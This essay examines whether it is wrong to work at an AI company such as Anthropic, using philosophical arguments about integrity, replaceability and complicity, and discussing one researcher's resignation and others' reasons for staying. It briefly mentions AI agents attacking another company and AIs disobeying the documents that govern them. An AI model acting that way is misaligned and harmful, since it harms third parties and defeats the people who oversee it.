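Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Amodei had answered many of the same criticisms from Calvin a month earlier, writing that much of what Calvin objected to followed from the "race to the top". He described the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, and its heavy use of Claude to speed up AI research, as ordinary business from before his call for a slower pace. In Pace's view, someone who thinks their product may kill everyone can't treat speeding up its development as ordinary business.

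Amodei has also tended to interpret criticism in ways that favor his own company. After Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* quotes him as saying that Coxon was criticizing "the dynamic of the industry as a whole", not Anthropic in particular. But Coxon had written that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

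Some critics think that a company can't warn people effectively about something it is building. Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who argues that Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI, because a company so worried about safety is doing it. People may reasonably infer that the danger can't be that bad. Others suspect that the warnings are advertising. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the common accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", frightening people to show how powerful its products are. A request to shut down the industry would be harder to dismiss in either way, because the company would lose nearly everything if the request were granted.

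A defender of Anthropic could answer that the company shouldn't ask to be stopped, because investors and customers might leave, politicians might stop listening, and a less careful company would take its place. That could be true, and on Nanda's reading it would settle the matter. Pace would be suspicious of the argument because it conveniently lets the company keep its business. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, thinks Anthropic is well placed to work on the problem, but that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, believes much the same. A less drastic option would be for Anthropic to adopt Miles's sentence as its own position and lobby for a law that stops everyone, without first closing down.

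Amodei can't honestly call for everyone to be stopped, because he thinks a shutdown would be a mistake. He has written that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could lead to cures for many other diseases. He therefore can't rely on the risk-reduction argument alone. He also needs to show that the benefits justify some risk of killing everyone, and he has no more right than any other chief executive to accept that tradeoff on the public's behalf.

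## The person who takes a job at such a company

Dario Amodei can decide whether Anthropic tries to build superintelligence, but an accountant or a new engineer there can't. You could think it wrong for the company to build the technology and still be unsure whether it is wrong to work there.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in the 1973 essay that also contains the story of Jim and the captives. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them all. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without George, and that the post will otherwise go to another young chemist who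 has no such scruples and will probably speed up the research.

A utilitarian will tell George to accept the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot a captive, but he doubted that accepting the job could be right for George.

Williams based his explanation on integrity, by which he meant living by the commitments that make you who you are. Utilitarians hold George as responsible for what the other chemist will do if George refuses the job as for what George does himself. George must therefore make weapons if the other applicant is keen, and must not if the other applicant is lazy. Williams thought it absurd to expect people to drop their deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans change which choice has the best consequences.

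Consequentialists can count George's misery at work as a harm of accepting the job. But George would be miserable because he thinks the work is wrong, so his misery can't be what makes it wrong. A better reply is that if he hates these weapons because they kill people, then he cares about delaying them, and taking the job would serve his conviction. Integrity also can't be enough to make an act right, since a committed racist might have to betray his deepest convictions to hire people fairly.

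This reply is good if George would delay the weapons. But he could delay them only by being a worse weapons chemist than the other man. He would have to hide this from his employer for years, or else work hard and become good at the job, in which case he would no longer delay the weapons. People at AI companies are rarely in this position. A safety researcher's employer pays for work the researcher believes in. Unlike George, who hoped his laboratory would fail, a researcher who makes the models more capable and defends this by saying that the company is careful wants the company to succeed.

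### If I don't, someone else will

Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One version is that your own part is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

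We can do the same calculation for an AI company. Suppose 2,000 researchers together add one percentage point to the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, or 40,000 per researcher. A researcher who contributed only a tenth as much as the average would still be responsible for 4,000 expected deaths.

Another version of the excuse is that someone else would do the work instead. In 2014 William MacAskill used this idea, called replaceability, to defend people who take controversial but well-paid jobs to give the money away. If a graduate turns down a bank, the bank hires the next applicant, who does about as much harm and probably gives less to charity. So taking the job adds little harm but greatly increases the amount given to charity.

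This assumes that the bank has a fixed number of posts. Often a new applicant adds to the total number of people doing the work. One more person who is willing to do a job lowers wages slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some other workers go elsewhere. Let *d* be the percentage by which employers cut jobs when wages rise by 1%, and *s* the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows. One extra willing worker then raises the total number of people employed by

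*d*/(*d* + *s*).

If *d* and *s* are equal, the newcomer adds half a job. If the employer has a fixed number of posts whatever the wage, *d* is zero and the newcomer adds nothing. If the employer will hire anyone good enough at the going rate, *d* is very large and the newcomer adds almost a whole job. Companies that compete for the same scarce researchers are probably closer to this last case.

If you take a job at Anthropic, the person who would otherwise have got it may join OpenAI instead, and the race would then have one more researcher than if you had stayed out.

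Some people are also much harder to replace than others. One participant in the LessWrong thread argued that a few people whose ideas were unpopular at the time made many of the breakthroughs, and doubted that anyone else would have produced GPT a month later if Alec Radford, who led the early work on it at OpenAI, had decided not to work on it. Another participant, a machine-learning expert who had chosen about ten years earlier not to make AI more capable, couldn't tell how much difference the choice had made. The expert had several good ideas years early but might have executed them badly, or might have sped OpenAI up by 2% just by asking good questions at lunch.

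Applicants can't know in advance how much difference they will make, so they should consider the average effect of a new researcher. If one researcher in a thousand brings superintelligence a year closer and the rest make no difference, each new researcher brings it nearly nine hours closer on average.

Replaceability also weakens the case for taking these jobs to do good. If someone equally worried about AI would have done the same safety research, you deserve no more credit for the research than blame for the harm. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic already attracts too much of the AI safety talent, and says he is mostly just accepting that he will make this worse. A safety researcher might be harder to replace at a company that fewer worried people want to join.

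### Helping with what other people do

Even if your work makes no difference, you may share responsibility for what you help other people to do. Philosophers call this complicity.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand planes took part, and the city would have burned just as badly without any one of them. Kutz thinks each airman was still accountable for the destruction, because each intended to do his part in something they were doing together, and that matters more than how much he added.

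In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin put more weight on what a person contributes. They suggest a rough formula for how much blame someone deserves for helping with a wrong:

*RBC* + *RS*.

*R* is how responsible the helper is for helping, which depends on whether they acted freely and knew what they were helping with. *B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much the helper contributed to it, and *S* is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Someone who couldn't have known what was going on has an *R* of zero and deserves no blame. When *B* is as large as human extinction, the helper may deserve a lot of blame for even a tiny contribution.

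Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, more than a million people fled to camps in neighboring countries. Many of the killers fled too and came to control some of the camps. Aid workers who fed the refugees were also feeding the killers, who took a share of the supplies and used the camps to regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in November 1994, while other sections stayed longer. Those who stayed were helping murderers, but they may still have been right to stay, because people would have died without them.

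Both accounts assume that the main act is wrong. If Anthropic really lowers the risk for everyone and is justified in building, helping it doesn't make its employees complicit in wrongdoing.

### Three kinds of work

Suppose instead that building superintelligence is wrong. Then the researchers who work on capabilities (making the models able to do more) have the weakest excuses. A company can train models only through them, so a rule against building applies to them directly. They also know a good deal about the danger, and the purpose of their job is to make models more capable. None of them wants anyone to die, but for Kutz, intending to build superintelligence together is enough to make them accountable, just as the airmen who bombed Dresden would have been accountable even if they had hoped everyone had already left the city.

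Safety researchers have a better case because they are trying to reduce the danger, but their work may still help the company build the technology. The method that made ChatGPT useful enough to sell came partly from safety research, and Anthropic couldn't release its Mythos models generally until the safeguards were ready. We could test a safety job by asking whether the work would still be worth doing if the company stopped building. Research on detecting when an AI is deceiving people would pass this test, but a filter for next month's product would not.

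Carlsmith's job is hard to classify as either safety work or product work. He helps write the document that describes how Claude should behave, and he admits that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey such documents. In that case, improving the document would do little to reduce the danger, though it may well make Claude a better product. He thinks the work is worth trying anyway, partly because even an obedient AI could cause a disaster by following badly written instructions.

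Administrative staff vary most in what they contribute and intend. A cook adds very little and may intend only to make lunch. A recruiter who persuades a researcher as good as Alec Radford to join may speed up the race more than most of the engineers do, and so may a lobbyist who gets a law weakened. Nanda argued that governments aren't the only ones who take part in risky projects, saying that uranium miners were also complicit in the atomic bomb and vaccine manufacturers in vaccines. These examples also show that if everyone who supplies a project shares the blame equally, hardly anyone is blameless.

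Pay makes the three kinds of work more alike. Accountants who are given shares in the company also profit when it does well in the race. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, this gives them some reason to share the company's purpose.

### What employees say for themselves

Carlsmith concedes that consequentialists have a good general reason not to join a harmful institution, because a new employee will usually strengthen whatever it is already doing. But he thinks the employee's own work can sometimes outweigh this effect. He believes this is true of Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who do safety research at Anthropic, and of people he knows at institutions he thinks are more likely to be harmful than Anthropic.

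He sees that this doesn't settle whether the work is permissible, since an act can do good and still break a moral rule. He has a "reasonably strong intuition" that at least some of these people aren't breaking one, but says he won't work the question out in detail. Lepora and Goodin's example of aid workers gives his intuition some support. If it can be right to run a clinic in a camp that killers control, it can presumably be right to study deception in AIs at a company that shouldn't be making them.

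One commenter thought Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he had ignored the obvious alternative of opposing the company from outside, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. The aid workers had no such alternative if they wanted to treat the refugees. Carlsmith does say his main doubt about the move is that he might do more good elsewhere, and that this is also the most likely reason he would leave.

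#### A capabilities researcher

Working on capabilities is harder to defend. A commenter in Samin's thread tells people to do alignment research at Anthropic "if you must", but never to do work that makes its AI more capable. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic defended the job on LessWrong, arguing that it lowers the risk of extinction overall. The researcher saw about a 25% chance that doing the job is a horrible and "immensely harmful" mistake, and thought the same work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

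A researcher who is 75% sure that their work reduces the risk can still be increasing it on average. Suppose the work lowers the risk by *a* if the researcher is right and raises it by *b* if not. It helps on average only if 0.75*a* is more than 0.25*b*, so *b* must be less than three times *a*. If being wrong would be immensely harmful, the benefit of being right must also be very large.

The researcher also denied that taking such a job usually breaks a constraint, because most people who take one don't believe the work is as harmful as their critics do. The researcher thought it takes a worse person to work for a tobacco company, even if AI turns out to do much more harm. Others answered that ignorance isn't much of an excuse, and that someone who helps elect a politician who turns out to be a crook bears some responsibility for putting things right. The researcher accepted that many employees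 were guilty of something like negligence, but thought most people would fail in the same way. Someone objected that most people don't fail in this way, because they don't work at AI companies.

This defense may help other employees, but the researcher who offered it knows about the danger as well as Hubinger does, so they must show that the work lowers the risk.

#### Stigma

The most hostile critic in the discussion wanted to label people in the industry evil, including safety researchers, whom the critic accused of helping to make the companies look responsible. The critic wanted to ostracize AI workers until they quit and blew the whistle, and then welcome them back. The critic argued that well-meaning people had been joining AI companies for ten years to nudge them toward safety and it hadn't worked, whereas the campaigns against slavery and landmines had succeeded partly by making people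 ashamed.

Others doubted that shaming AI researchers would work. One pointed out that campaigners have improved the treatment of animals by changing laws, not by shaming factory farm workers. The critic answered that police won't enforce a law against building superintelligence unless they already think building it is wrong. That seems true, but people can learn that an activity is wrong without hating everyone who does it. Shame also most affects people who are already uneasy, and a company may be more dangerous after they leave.

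Pace agreed with much of the substance. Pace thinks that most people at the big AI companies are contributing to the worst atrocity in history and doing something morally forbidden, and that it might even be reasonable for a body like the United Nations to prosecute nearly all of them. But Pace wouldn't call most of them evil, because someone who takes part in an atrocity might not do terrible things in other circumstances.

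Pace had already compared AI companies with political factions whose supporters want genocide. Pace told Nanda that if your party commits genocide, you bear some responsibility even if you were an official who didn't particularly want it and "only did paperwork". This is close to Kutz's view. But the official has joined a party whose supporters want their neighbors dead, whereas nobody at an AI company is supposed to want that. The comparison therefore fits employees' contributions better than their intentions.

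When others in the same discussion brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps, an alignment researcher at OpenAI objected that the comparison was abhorrent. The Nazis had killed much of the researcher's extended family. Another participant instead suggested Thomas Midgley, the engineer who insisted that leaded gasoline was safe after seeing evidence that it wasn't. That comparison is fair for employees who dismiss the danger, but not for Hubinger, who says publicly that AI could kill everyone.

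### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, did capabilities work in pretraining, the stage of training in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data. According to Queally, who draws on an interview in The Wall Street Journal, Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts earnest, but came to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

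He resigned on September 8, after four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, so he left two months too early to keep his. He kept his OpenAI shares.

#### Constraints and forecasts

Some of Coxon's reasons would hold whatever the risk estimates were. He told The Wall Street Journal that he didn't want to take part in the rush to build self-improving AI. In the thread quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he also wrote that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat program its staff use. He is objecting there to who is deciding, so a company could answer him by getting proper authority, but not by showing that its participation cuts the risk from 30% to 26%.

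Other reasons were forecasts. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He also thought that recent incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, had made American companies more likely to agree to slow down. These reasons would be much weaker if Anthropic resisted the pressure for years and every attempt at an agreement failed.

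He also wrote that trying to solve alignment in a hurry should require "extraordinary confidence" that there is no better way. This requirement combines the two, because it is a rule about how sure a company must be, and the evidence determines whether the company meets it. A consequentialist could accept the rule as a safeguard against overconfidence.

At Stanford University in November, Coxon said he wasn't sure that leaving had been right and that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he didn't rule out going back. These doubts don't necessarily mean he was a consequentialist changing his estimate, because the job he imagined doing was not his old one. Someone can consistently refuse ever to train a more powerful model and still wonder whether to do safety research at the company that trains it.

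#### The colleagues who stayed

The best-known replies came from people who agreed with him. Hubinger endorsed what Coxon wrote about the danger, but added that the risk from present models was low and that the worry was superintelligence arising from AIs that improve themselves. Samuel Marks, who does safety research in the hope of making extinction less likely, says in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more worried, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

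Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads Coxon's exit and Hubinger's reply as opposite answers to the argument that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. But Hubinger and Marks work on safety, while Coxon was helping to make the models more capable. All three could have acted as they did that September while believing that capabilities research is wrong and safety research is permissible.

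### What quitting and staying tell other people

People who hear that an employee has resigned will reasonably ask what the employee gave up. Coxon's warning is more credible because he gave up his Anthropic shares, and Mills contrasts him with researchers who left other companies after years of work and presumably already owned their shares. Coxon's OpenAI shares, which he had kept, made his warning less credible. At Stanford, the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he hadn't given them up, and Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said that he liked money. After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organizations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

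The shares matter to whether Coxon was following a moral constraint, because a person who thinks it is wrong to take part in something should normally be reluctant to keep profiting from it. Coxon apparently came to accept this. The shares have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. If anything, someone who would profit from OpenAI's success has a reason to play the danger down.

A resignation also has to be clear for others to learn from it. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril" from many connected crises. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, complains that the letter was cryptic and had almost no specifics. Readers couldn't tell whether Sharma thought Anthropic was doing wrong. Coxon named both companies and what he objected to, and his post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

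A worried researcher who stays can mislead people in the other direction, because outsiders may infer that the danger is tolerable or that the company deserves their trust. Carlsmith wrote his long essay partly to prevent this. He says his joining does signal something, since he feels better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors. But he thinks he is much more worried about misaligned AI than most of Anthropic's staff and leaders, and he suspects he would push harder for regulation. Few people who hear that a well-known critic has joined Anthropic will read these qualifications.

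He also took steps to keep his independence. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about everything else if he makes clear he is speaking for himself. If he can't write as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to quit and can afford for Anthropic's shares to lose value. These precautions are sensible, though he admits that social pressure could still affect what he says, and that working with people who think alike could change what he believes.

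Employees have some power that they would lose by leaving. Many of them signed July's open letter on pacing AI development, and the companies need these people. Coxon said at Stanford that the companies talk about slowing down without meaning it, to avoid a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, the fear of resignations already affects what the companies say, and a larger threat might affect what they do. An employee who resigns can no longer threaten to leave, but if nobody ever resigns, the companies have no reason to fear that anyone will.

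Employees who stay for this reason should therefore decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell their colleagues. A company would find it hard to ignore a hundred researchers who publicly promised to resign if it let AIs design their successors without outside approval. A researcher who says only that they might leave if things get bad enough gives the company little reason to change, and can easily put off the decision each time things get slightly worse.
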